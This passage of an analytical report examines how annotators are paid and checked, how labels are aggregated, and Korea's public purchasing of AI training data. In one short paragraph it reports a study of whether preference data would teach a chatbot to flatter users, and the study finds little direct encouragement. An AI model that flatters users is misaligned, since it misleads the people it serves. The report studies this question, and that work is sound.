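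In a long project, the rule could also drive away good annotators. Someone who is right 95 percent of the time and answers ten gold items has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one wrong and losing the whole bonus. A ministry would have to accept fewer labels on difficult items, which conflicts with a contract for a fixed volume. The rule can't help when annotators are confidently wrong, as all five were in the ibuprofen example.

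### Bonuses when there is no right answer

All of these bonuses depend on someone knowing the correct answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, consider what happens when the items are preference comparisons. In one of their models, an annotator judges a pair properly with probability $\theta$ and otherwise picks at random. If a share $p$ of careful people prefer answer A, this annotator chooses A with probability

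$$\theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

When 95 percent of careful people prefer A, a careful annotator chooses it 95 percent of the time and a random clicker 50 percent. Eleven such gold items are enough to tell the two annotators apart, with less than a 5 percent chance of mistaking either for the other. When only 60 percent of careful people prefer A, the same accuracy takes about 270 items.

A bonus based on close pairs would also be unfair, because a careful annotator's answer would be marked wrong 40 percent of the time. Annotators whose tastes differ from the majority's, such as the older people in the Indian example who prefer formal Hindi, would miss the bonus more often. They would either learn to imitate the majority or leave.

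Liu and colleagues want gold items to have highly certain answers and a format that resembles the rest of the work. In trials on the recruitment platform Prolific, these items revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which are instructions to pick a particular answer. But an annotator could still earn the full bonus by rejecting obviously bad answers and choosing at random when both answers looked decent.

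Adding more gold items also helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. In the model, annotators adjust their effort to the test, and the test's error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ gold items, far more slowly than the usual exponential rate.

#### Paying people by their peers' answers

Peer-comparison payments depend on how an annotator's answers compare with other annotators' answers, rather than with gold items. The simplest version pays a bonus when two people make the same choice. Suppose an annotator prefers answer B but expects 70 percent of colleagues to choose A, and a match is worth 50 won. The annotator can expect to earn 15 won on average by answering honestly and 35 by choosing A. The scheme therefore pays people to hide minority opinions, which are part of what a developer collecting preferences needs to know.

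A cleverer scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each person for an answer and for a guess at how many others will choose it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

If people predict on average that 30 percent will choose B and 40 percent do, B scores about 0.29. The other 60 percent choose A, against a predicted 70 percent, so A scores about −0.15 and the minority answer earns more. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do. Annotators also earn points for accurate predictions, which discourages them from deliberately underestimating how many people will choose their own answer.

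Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 financial, social and mixed incentive schemes in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011). Workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating their peers' answers. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), which reproduces part of the researchers' summary, the two most effective schemes were the Bayesian truth serum and one that cut the pay of people who disagreed with their peers. Each scheme added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08, an improvement of nearly a quarter. Purely social incentives had no measurable effect.

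Those questions had correct answers, so people who agreed with others were often right. The results give little reason to expect the same payments to bring out honest opinions on chatbot answers, and the penalty for disagreement would fall on people whose honest opinions differed from those of others.

Annotators in a group chat could also match every time without reading anything, by agreeing to choose the longer answer. One remedy is to subtract the rate at which two people's choices match on unrelated items from the rate at which they match on shared ones. This works against people who always click the first answer, because they match equally often on both. It wouldn't catch people who choose the longer answer, because if the order is random, they would match on every shared pair but only about half of unrelated ones, just as people who genuinely agree would.

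### Passing the work to a chatbot

Annotators can now also save time by using language models. In the piece-rate example, an annotator who pasted each item into a chatbot and copied its choice might take ten seconds instead of 60. At 100 won an item, they would earn 36,000 won an hour, six times as much as by working carefully and twice as much as by rushing. An hourly wage would remove that gain, though a bored annotator might still use the chatbot to avoid reading.

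Beck and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what can happen when people check a machine's answers. Every participant openly received suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many annotators secretly use a machine. The participants who thought most highly of AI let more of its errors through than the sceptics did, so annotators who trust a chatbot enough to hand over their work are probably poorly suited to catching its mistakes.

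The usual checks would be weak against this kind of shortcut. A good chatbot could pass most gold items, particularly those with one clearly better answer, so the annotator might earn an accuracy bonus. Giving the same item to several annotators wouldn't help much either, because if three of them consulted the same chatbot, their labels would agree closely. The buyer would have paid three times for one chatbot's judgement, and peer-comparison payments would reward the annotators for agreeing.

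If annotators send their questions to an AI model, the factual labels could still be better than hasty human work. Preference labels would be invalid even if every choice was sensible, because the developer wanted to know what people prefer. The ministry's 2026 call requires annotators to be Korean nationals living in South Korea, but such a rule would achieve little if some of them used an American or Chinese model to answer.

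A platform could look for this by running popular chatbots on a sample of pairs and comparing their choices with each annotator's. An annotator who matches one chatbot on 95 percent of close pairs, when colleagues match it on 65 percent, would be worth checking. The match rate alone wouldn't prove anything, since a person may honestly prefer the same answers the chatbot picks. The manager could ask the annotator to explain a few choices in a live call, much as the IndicVoices team used calls to confirm who was speaking.

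## Datasets and models that keep annotator disagreement

Annotators may make unusual choices because they weren't paying attention, read the instructions differently, or preferred the other answer. Votes, bonuses and acceptance checks often count all of these as mistakes.

### Why annotators disagree

Disagreement has at least four sources, and each calls for a different response.

| Source | Example | What would help |
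|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator always picks the answer on the left | Removing that person's labels and changing the incentives |
| Unclear instructions | The manual asks for the "better" answer but doesn't say whether a polite tone can make up for a factual mistake | A clearer rule |
| Ambiguous item | A user tells a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes the server, while the other prints a command prompt | Recording both readings |
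| Differing values | A user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer refuses and the other lists some | Recording who prefers which answer |

The database and pet prompts come from real preference datasets. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual choices behind two datasets previously published with only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

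The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. Differences in length contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44 percent in the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently, contributed to only 14 and 24 percent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

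The researchers may be underestimating how much disagreement comes from careless annotators. They inferred the reasons from the text, and two answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a random click could look like a preference for brevity. They agreed only moderately about the reasons, with kappas just under 0.6. A better test would show annotators some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Someone with a settled preference should usually repeat it, while someone clicking at random would match their earlier choice only about half the time.

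### What a majority vote can fix

The simplest form of aggregation is a majority vote. Suppose three annotators each label 80 percent of items correctly on a task with two options, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If three annotators are each 80 percent accurate and make independent mistakes, a majority vote raises accuracy to 89.6 percent. But if all their mistakes come from a misleading sentence in the manual that affects 20 percent of items, and they all read it the same way, they get the same items wrong. The majority is then still 80 percent accurate. If the manual caused half of each person's errors and the rest were independent, the majority would be right about 87 percent of the time.

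Two annotators with independent errors would agree on 68 percent of items, while two who shared the misreading would agree on all of them. A contract that paid for agreement would therefore favour the less accurate dataset.

### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published an algorithm that gives accurate annotators more weight, without needing items whose correct labels are already known. As Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar explain in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017), the algorithm alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating each annotator's error rates.

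Suppose annotators A, B and C mark the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. For simplicity, assume that both labels are equally common and that each annotator is equally likely to err in either direction.

| Who disagrees with the other two | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47 |
| B | 21 |
| C | 21 |
| A | 11 |

1. The algorithm starts by treating the majority's label as true. By that standard, A is right on 89 answers, and B and C are right on 79 each.
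2. It uses these accuracy rates to estimate the labels again. When A stands alone, either A is right and the others are both wrong, which has a weight of 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039, or A is wrong and the others are both right, which has a weight of 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. The probability that A is right is 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069), or about 36 percent.
3. It estimates the accuracy rates again, counting each of those 11 answers as 36 percent in A's favour. A's estimated accuracy is now 88 percent, while B's and C's falls to 75 percent.
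4. It repeats the last two steps until the figures stop changing. The probability that A is right when alone rises to 46 percent, then 50, and finally settles at 78. The estimated accuracy rates settle at 95 percent for A and 70 percent for B and C.

The final labels match A's rather than B's and C's on all 11 answers, because B and C agree on only 58 of the 100 answers. That would be surprisingly few if both were accurate. If the assumptions hold, the algorithm raises accuracy from 89 percent with majority vote to 95 percent.

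The full version estimates separate error rates for each true label, since an annotator may often miss unsafe answers but rarely condemn safe ones. The probability that an item's true label is $k$ is then

$$P(k \mid z_1, \dots, z_r) = \frac{q_k \prod_{j=1}^{r} \pi^{(j)}_{k z_j}}{\sum_{k'} q_{k'} \prod_{j=1}^{r} \pi^{(j)}_{k' z_j}}$$

Here $q_k$ is the estimated share of items whose true label is $k$, $z_j$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave, and $\pi^{(j)}_{k z_j}$ is the estimated probability that annotator $j$ gives label $z_j$ when the true label is $k$.

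#### When the minority isn't wrong

The algorithm assumes that every item has one true label and that annotators' errors are independent given that label. Assuming one true label can be harmful when people disagree for good reasons.

Suppose five annotators mark 100 comments as offensive or acceptable. All five agree that 30 are offensive and 50 are acceptable. The other 20 comments mock a regional dialect. The two annotators who speak the dialect call all 20 offensive, and the other three call them acceptable.

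By majority vote, 70 comments are acceptable. The algorithm therefore estimates that each dialect speaker wrongly rejects 20 of these 70 comments, or 29 percent, and that the other three annotators never make mistakes. It then assigns a probability of 100 percent that the 20 comments are acceptable, even though the annotators split three to two on them. Repeating the steps doesn't change the result.

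The estimated error rates apply to every comment, so even on other subjects, a dialect speaker's "offensive" label now raises the odds that a comment is offensive by a factor of only 3.5. A manager who saw the estimates might even dismiss both annotators, but should first check which comments they disputed. Careless errors would probably be scattered across subjects, while the comments these annotators disputed all concern the dialect.

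Khetan and colleagues note that projects rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, and that the algorithm then improves little on a majority vote. With only one label per item, it can't work at all, because each annotator is compared only with their own label and appears perfect. Khetan and colleagues get around this by training a classifier on everyone's labels and comparing each annotator with its predictions. A ministry could use this method to check a dataset with one label per item, if it has recorded who labelled what. But the classifier would mostly learn the majority's view of the dialect, so the same two people could look unreliable again.

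### Ways to keep the split

A soft label keeps the proportions of a vote. If three of five annotators prefer answer A, it stores 60/40 rather than "A". When a model gives A a probability of $p$, the training penalty is

$$-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln (1-p)$$

If 60 percent of annotators prefer response A and the dataset keeps that split as a soft label, the training penalty is smallest when the model's predicted probability $p$ that A is preferred is 0.6. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, that is a gap of about 0.41 points between the two responses' scores. If the dataset kept only the majority's choice, the penalty would keep falling as $p$ approached 1, so training would push the scores further apart. Soft labels from small groups are imprecise, though. If 60 percent of the public prefers A, three randomly chosen people will still all choose the same response 28 percent of the time.

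A soft label shows how many people disagreed but not whether the same people disagree every time. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept track of who disagreed by training a model to predict each annotator's answer. Most of the network is shared and learns from all the labels, but each annotator has a separate output layer. To get a single label, the model takes a majority vote of its predictions.

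The new model was first tested on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had checked for hate speech. Against the annotators' majority vote, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels. Training a separate model for each annotator did worse, at 53.5, because each model learned from only one person's labels.

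On emotions, with 82 annotators, the new model did better for joy and sadness but worse for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Many annotators had supplied few labels. After the researchers removed those with fewer than 1,000, the model did better on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. Davani and colleagues describe their method as matching or outperforming the usual one, which is fair for hate speech but somewhat overstates the results for emotions. The method had a clearer advantage in predicting which posts people would disagree about.

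A public programme with tens of thousands of temporary workers might not collect enough labels from each person to model them individually. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive alternative that groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. In tests on several subjective tasks, it outperformed both majority-vote models and models of individual annotators. Those tasks involved classifying text, so the gains may not carry over to reward models.

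#### Separate scores for different groups

A reward model could likewise score each answer separately for each group. In the earlier Indian example, 80 percent of people over 60 preferred a formal Hindi answer, while 70 percent of everyone else preferred an everyday one. Such a model would score the formal answer 1.39 points higher than the everyday one for the older group and 0.85 points lower for everyone else.

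If the user's group is known, the chatbot can use that group's score. Otherwise, someone has to choose a rule for combining the groups' scores. The everyday answer wins if every comparison counts equally. The formal answer wins if the rule minimises the largest loss to any group, because the older group would lose 1.39 points with the everyday answer, while the others would lose only 0.85 with the formal one. Comparing these losses assumes that a point means the same to both groups. Keeping disagreement in the data postpones the choice between groups, but it allows someone to make that choice openly.

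#### Scores with a spread

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried a reward model that predicts each answer's average score and how widely people's scores would vary. They tested whether it could identify the answer annotators preferred and distinguish pairs of answers that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. They scored the second test by the probability that the model ranks a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

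| Reward model | Preferred answer, MultiPref | Disputed pairs, MultiPref | Preferred answer, HelpSteer2 | Disputed pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 45.8% | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 43.8% | 67.8% | 48.9% |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.2% |
| Probabilities for scores of 1 to 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 64.8% |

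Modelling the spread made practically no difference to how well the model predicted people's choices. It helped the model find disputed pairs, but the result, 61.5 percent, was still modest. The Bradley–Terry model trained on every label was no better than guessing at finding disputed pairs, so keeping all the labels wasn't enough by itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the new reward models, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would notice any improvement.

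### Three datasets that record who disagreed

Researchers need data from many identifiable people to test such methods. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains two sets of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to talk to chatbots and rate the answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset built at Meta from choices among four answers.

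| Dataset | People | Countries | Size | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 123 | US | 350 conversations | All 123 rated every conversation |
| DICES-990 | 173 | US and India | 990 conversations | 60 to 70 people per conversation |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | 8,011 conversations | One person per conversation |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 people on 2,582 prompts |

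#### DICES

The DICES conversations came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the smaller set of 350 conversations, annotators answered 16 questions about possible harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" counted as rating the conversation unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues also had safety experts label every conversation in this set.

The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent of the items. On 30 percent, the experts said "unsafe" and most of the crowd said "safe", and on only 4 percent was it the reverse. The crowd may have missed real dangers, or the experts, who write safety guidelines for a living, may have been stricter than the public. The labels alone don't show which. Either way, if a contractor had used the experts' labels as the correct answers for gold items, an annotator who always agreed with the crowd's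 majority would have failed about a third of them.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Speed is a reasonable warning sign when the typical conversation takes two minutes. The same-label rule is riskier because it could exclude someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from noise.

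#### PRISM

PRISM participants chose their own topics, and the instructions encouraged them to include some about their values or controversial matters. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer with a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". They earned £9 an hour and took about 70 minutes. The models date from 2023, so their ranking is no longer useful, but it still shows how much the choice of participants can matter.

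Kirk and colleagues found that one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. They also simulated small panels that chose one model for everyone. Panels of 100 white Americans did about as well as representative panels for the US population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white, a difference that an average satisfaction score would have hidden.

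In the US sample, even the most popular model had a 45 percent chance of being someone's favourite among four. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that no single model will satisfy everyone. Most people could still have preferred that model to any one of its rivals. If a model beat each of three rivals 77 percent of the time, independently, it would come first 45 percent of the time.

Because each PRISM conversation belongs to one person, researchers can't directly compare different people's reactions to the same answers. Kirk and colleagues found some similar conversations, including those of 14 people who had asked whether God exists, but the participants' preferences still differed. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026) also criticises the dataset for lacking diversity in values.

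#### Community Alignment

Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspected that the answers in preference datasets were too similar to show what people value. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences within every country, for example between people who preferred religious or traditional answers and people who preferred secular ones. But 21 language models, answering the same questions in English, nearly always gave secular and individualist answers. A typical set of four answers had only a 15 percent chance of including a traditional one.

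Annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown, which limits what any number of them can teach a model. If four answers about grief all recommend therapy and none mentions prayer, a religious person can't express a preference for prayer. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the chance of at least one traditional answer to 60 percent.

The researchers then trained models to favour traditional, secular, individualist or security-minded answers. Four common training methods barely changed the models' behaviour when they used PRISM's original answers. With the more varied answers, three of those methods produced models that beat the untrained versions in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. This is strong evidence that the choice of answers matters. But GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't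 show that real people from each group preferred the new models.

Meta paid the dataset's annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, and gave them training and attention checks. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The typical annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn each annotator's preferences.

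*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined whether annotators' choices in the English part of Community Alignment would teach a chatbot to flatter users. The chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 16.5 percent of pairs and less in 15.7 percent, so the data gives little direct encouragement to flattery. This may reflect the answers as much as the annotators, since the two answers were equally agreeable in 68 percent of pairs.

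### What an acceptance check can do to disagreement

A public contract that requires one correct label per item would exclude most of what makes these datasets useful. A fixed target for annotator agreement could do more harm, because contractors can meet it by changing which items they deliver.

Suppose a contract requires 80 percent agreement. A contractor has 500 clear preference pairs, on which annotators agree 95 percent of the time, and 500 close pairs, on which they agree 55 percent of the time. The average is 75 percent, so the batch fails. If the contractor drops 200 of the close pairs, the average rises to 80 percent and the batch passes, even though the remaining labels are no better than before.

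None of the evidence on the Korean, Chinese or Indian programmes documents a contractor dropping disputed items from preference data. The idea that contractors might do so is an inference from the incentives, though developers do sometimes drop such items. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that the original public version of HelpSteer2, which had about 10,000 pairs, excluded pairs with high disagreement. Its developers did this without a government inspector to satisfy.

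The evidence on coaching is similar. OntoNotes revised its word senses until annotators agreed 90 percent of the time, and a manager on the Korean video project decided when a man in uniform counted as a firefighter. These cases show that projects steer annotators towards uniform labels, often for good reasons, but not that an acceptance check led anyone to coach them on matters of taste. Testing this would require comparing labels from similar contracts with and without an agreement target.

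A ministry can reduce the risk by using gold items only for facts and clear rules. The contractor could still report agreement on matters of taste, but its pay would not depend on it. The contract could also require the contractor to deliver every individual label, with a code in place of the annotator's name, and to list every item and person removed, with reasons. An inspector could then check whether the missing pairs were mostly ones that annotators disagreed on.

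Academic papers aren't a sufficient model for such reporting. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from research papers. The papers usually gave the number of items, but they described annotators' training for only 19 percent of tasks and their language skills for 24 percent. They often didn't report agreement figures or how the project resolved disagreements.

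### How to spend 30,000 judgments

A ministry that can pay for 30,000 judgments has to choose between having 30,000 items labelled once and 6,000 items labelled five times. If annotators are independently right 80 percent of the time, labelling each item once gives 24,000 correct labels and 6,000 wrong ones. Labelling each item five times and taking the majority vote gives about 5,650 correct labels and 350 wrong ones.

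#### Choosing the better of two models

To find out which of two classifiers is more accurate, it is generally best to collect one label each for as many items as possible, as Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice*.

Suppose two classifiers give different answers on 10 percent of items, and the better one is right on 52 percent of those. With 30,000 items labelled once each, the classifiers differ on 3,000. Because some labels are wrong, the better classifier would match an average of 51.2 percent of the labels on those items, and it would score higher than the other about 91 percent of the time. With 6,000 items labelled five times each, the classifiers differ on only 600. The cleaner labels raise the average match rate to 51.8 percent, but chance has more influence in the smaller sample, so the better classifier would score higher only about 81 percent of the time.

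*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using real human ratings. For the same number of judgments, rankings were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated half as many.

Collecting five labels per item can become slightly better than collecting one if the items themselves are expensive. If a specialist has to write each question and this costs as much as four judgments, the same money buys 6,000 questions with one label each or about 3,300 with five. The better classifier would then come out ahead 72 percent of the time with single labels and 74 percent with five.

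#### Measuring the range of opinion

A single label can't show whether people are divided about an item, and five give only a rough idea. If 60 percent of people prefer an answer, the share in a group of five will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. With 20 people, the typical error falls to 11 points.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used patterns from real ratings, including DICES, to simulate the choice between rating more items and having more people rate each item. It compared two artificial models, one that answered with the same range of opinions as people and one with added noise. For every dataset, 1,000 judgments or fewer were enough to tell the models apart reliably on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten people per item. A later summary, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), advises testers to add items if they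 want to match the majority's answer, and to add people per item if they want to capture the range of opinion.

This is compatible with Dorner and Hardt's proof, because the two projects measure different things. However, the simulated models gave as many answers to each item as the people did, whereas a safety classifier usually gives only one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that several measures needed 500 judgments under one way of simulating annotators and 2,500 under another, so 1,000 isn't a safe minimum.

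#### Training a model

For training, whether it is better to label many items once or fewer items repeatedly depends on how noisy the labels are. Khetan and colleagues showed mathematically that labelling many items once is better when annotators are accurate enough, and their image experiments supported this. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added errors to a set of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old items became more valuable as the noise increased.

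*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a reward model's training data barely improved the model, while adding pairs that had gone through a selection process steadily improved it. A ministry that paid by the number of pairs might therefore get a large dataset of little use.

Projects can vary the number of annotators per item. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, simulated a rule that kept adding annotators until their answers were clear enough. Most items needed three people, difficult ones needed up to 15, and the average was about seven. This gave better results for the money than a fixed number. Another simulation, in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), used estimates of annotators' accuracy to decide when to stop, so that a budget of 15,000 labels covered 23 to 50 percent more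 images.

For preference data, a rule that keeps collecting judgments on each pair until people agree would spend most of the money on pairs where they never will. Dividing the budget in advance would be simpler. With 30,000 judgments, a ministry could buy single choices on 20,000 pairs for training and have 20 people judge each of another 500. It could use the smaller set to find out which subjects divide people, and whether a reward model trained on the larger set overestimates how many people share the majority's preference.

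## Preference and safety data bought with public money

South Korea's government has paid for preference and safety data through the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a competition to build a leading Korean language model. The project began in June 2025 and aims for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government chose five teams and later cut them to three: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

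### What the teams built

The government spent 15 billion won (about 10 million US dollars) in 2025 on building and processing data for the first stage, according to *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim. The 29 datasets the government published on AI Hub in August 2026 contain about 35.44 million items. Financial News' *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free* (2026) lists what each team built, but it is hard to tell from the published descriptions how much of the data people made.

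| Team | Main contents | Evidence of human work in the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | 2.86 million videos, 15.5 million texts such as captions, 12 million spoken question-and-answer pairs | None for the captions and answers |
| Upstage | 1 trillion tokens of text for initial training, 500,000 post-training items | The label "user preference data" on part of the post-training items |
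| SK Telecom | Hard reasoning problems, speech and image data, about 10,000 red-team records | None |
| NC AI | Seven datasets drawn from industrial documents and customer-service recordings | The recorded conversations |
| LG AI Research | More than 170,000 video clips of household tasks | Filming in 50 real homes |

The preference data is in Upstage's share. Kim's (2026) *Dokpamo's 5 Teams Analyze 35.44 Million AI Data Points* mentions "user preference data" among the company's post-training items, alongside data on knowledge and on acting as an agent. Post-training covers everything a developer teaches a model after it has learned from raw text. For example, LG AI Research's *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology* divides it into three stages, starting with examples of how to follow instructions. Most of Upstage's 500,000 items could therefore be demonstrations, and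 only a few thousand could be preference comparisons.

Kim doesn't say how many comparisons there were, how annotators ranked the answers, who the annotators were, what they earned or how often they agreed. The phrase "user preference" could mean that people chose between two answers, that they rated single answers, or that a model predicted what users would like.

The budget doesn't show whether people made these items. If all 500,000 were comparisons that took five minutes each, the work would have taken about 42,000 hours and cost about 420 million won at the 2025 minimum wage of 10,030 won an hour. That is 14 percent of Upstage's money if the five teams received equal shares. Upstage could have afforded it, though specialists would have cost more.

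Software probably generated most of Naver's 27.5 million captions and spoken answers, unless Naver already had them. An equal share of the budget would have given Naver 3 billion won, or 109 won per item, which buys 39 seconds of work at the minimum wage and leaves nothing for the videos. Naver's items make up about 86 percent of the release, so the headline total is almost useless as a guide to how much human judgement the government bought.

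#### Ten thousand safety records

Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into giving harmful answers so its developer can find and fix weaknesses. SK Telecom's records reflect Korean law and what Financial News calls "the common values of Korean society". The published descriptions don't specify whether people or models wrote the prompts, or whether each record includes a judgement of the model's answer. Without such judgements, the records are useful as test questions but contain no human feedback.

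Law and values need different checks. Suppose a user asks whether they may secretly record a conversation with their boss. Korean law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, while some American states require everyone's consent, so training on a translated American dataset could lead a model to give the wrong answer. A Korean lawyer could check this example.

A user might ask for help telling their parents that they won't attend the family's ancestral rites. One answer drafts a polite refusal, and the other urges the user to go. A lawyer can't settle which is better, and Koreans of different ages may well disagree. If SK Telecom marked one answer as correct, someone had to decide which values were common. This is a milder form of the problem with China's political content rules. The ministry could make the decision easier to examine by publishing the labelling manual.

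Because the records are public, any developer can now train on them, so a model that handles all 10,000 well may only have learned those particular provocations. The project's mathematics test avoids this problem because its makers are keeping the questions private until late 2026.

The arrangement has one clear advantage over most of the older AI Hub projects, because each team planned data for its own model and so had a direct reason to care whether the labels were good. Teams only had to publish half of their publicly funded data, so they could select what to release. Four teams released everything that passed the checks, while Shin & Kim report that LG chose its share statistically. Outsiders can use that share to estimate the quality of the rest if LG drew it at random, but not if LG picked the cleanest clips.

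### What the ministry asks contractors for

The Ministry of Science and ICT also buys data that all the competing teams can share. Its calls for proposals show its quality requirements more clearly than the announcements do, although they cover exam questions and lectures rather than preference comparisons. In April 2026, its *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(1차) 공고문(재공고)* (2026) offered 1.35 billion won for at least 135,000 questions from professional and vocational exams, and 1 billion won for at least 20,000 harder ones from sources such as olympiads. That is 10,000 won per ordinary question and 50,000 won per hard one.

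Each question needs an answer and a step-by-step solution that also explains why the wrong options are wrong. Contractors must remove duplicate questions and replace any that inspectors find. Questions written by generative AI don't count towards the volume. For the vocational exams, the ministry recommends that 10 percent of questions be easy, 50 percent medium and 40 percent hard.

These requirements are sensible, but the timetable is odd because the full volume of data was due before the project set its quality indicators. Contractors were to sign their agreements and deliver all the data in the fourth week of May. The model teams would request changes in early July, and the project would set its quality indicators and begin checking in early August. Final delivery was due in mid-September, two weeks before the project ended. The Ministry of Science and ICT planned the same order for the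 lecture recordings it requested that August, with contracts in September and quality indicators in November.

Setting the indicators late lets the people who will use the data help define what good data is, but contractors then have to price the work before they know the standard. A contractor who has budgeted for one reviewer per question can't easily add a second in August. The problem would be worse for preference data, because the number of people who judge each pair must be planned from the start.

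Quality also counts for little in choosing the contractors. Bids need 70 out of 100 points to qualify. Quality targets and verification are worth 10 points, while evidence of the right to use the data is worth 15, so a bidder with no credible plan for checking answers could still score 90. The contractor would have to fix only the faults found in the final check before receiving the final payment.

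Bidders must explain how they will protect workers and pay them properly. The ministry reimburses payments to crowdworkers only if they are made before the project ends, so paying annotators for late corrections could be difficult.

#### Adapting the rules to preference comparisons

The ban on AI-written material wouldn't work for preference comparisons, because models normally write the answers that people compare. A contract would have to allow model-written answers but count only choices made by people. The requirement to explain wrong options would carry over well, because the explanations would help reviewers separate errors they can check, such as "gives the wrong dose", from matters of taste, such as "sounds cold".

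A developer can also turn exam questions into preference pairs without asking anyone to compare answers. Seoul National University did this for a model called Llama-Thunder-LLM, using the correct option of a multiple-choice question as the chosen response and a wrong option as the rejected one. At least 60 percent of the ministry's 135,000 exam questions, or 81,000, must be multiple choice. If each had four options, those 81,000 questions would yield 243,000 pairs, one for each wrong option.

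Preference pairs made from exam questions are cheap and mostly reliable, because an exam board has already decided which option is right. But they can only teach a model to prefer correct answers. They contain nothing about tone, or about how to respond when a question has no settled answer, which is where developers most need to know what people think.

### The dispute over the mathematics test

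The project's mathematics test shows how hard it can be to check expert work even when every question has a right answer. Son, Kim and colleagues built the test, described in *Soohak* (2026), between August and December 2025 with about 800 million won of government money. It has 1,141 items, including 340 hard problems and 99 deliberately flawed ones that a model should refuse to answer. The funding comes to roughly 700,000 won per item, 14 times what the ministry offered for a hard exam question.

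Contributors earned between $36 and $3,623 for each accepted question, up to $20,000 per person. Nearly half of the public money, $260,000, was set aside to pay them. A question's difficulty determined its category and therefore its price. A question qualified as hard only if several large language models all failed to solve it.

This selection method can also favour faulty questions, because a model appears to fail when the contributor's own answer is wrong. Suppose 3 percent of submitted questions have wrong answers, and the models solve 90 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 questions, 97 sound ones and 30 faulty ones would pass as hard. Before any review, about 24 percent of the selected questions would have wrong answers, compared with 3 percent of those submitted.

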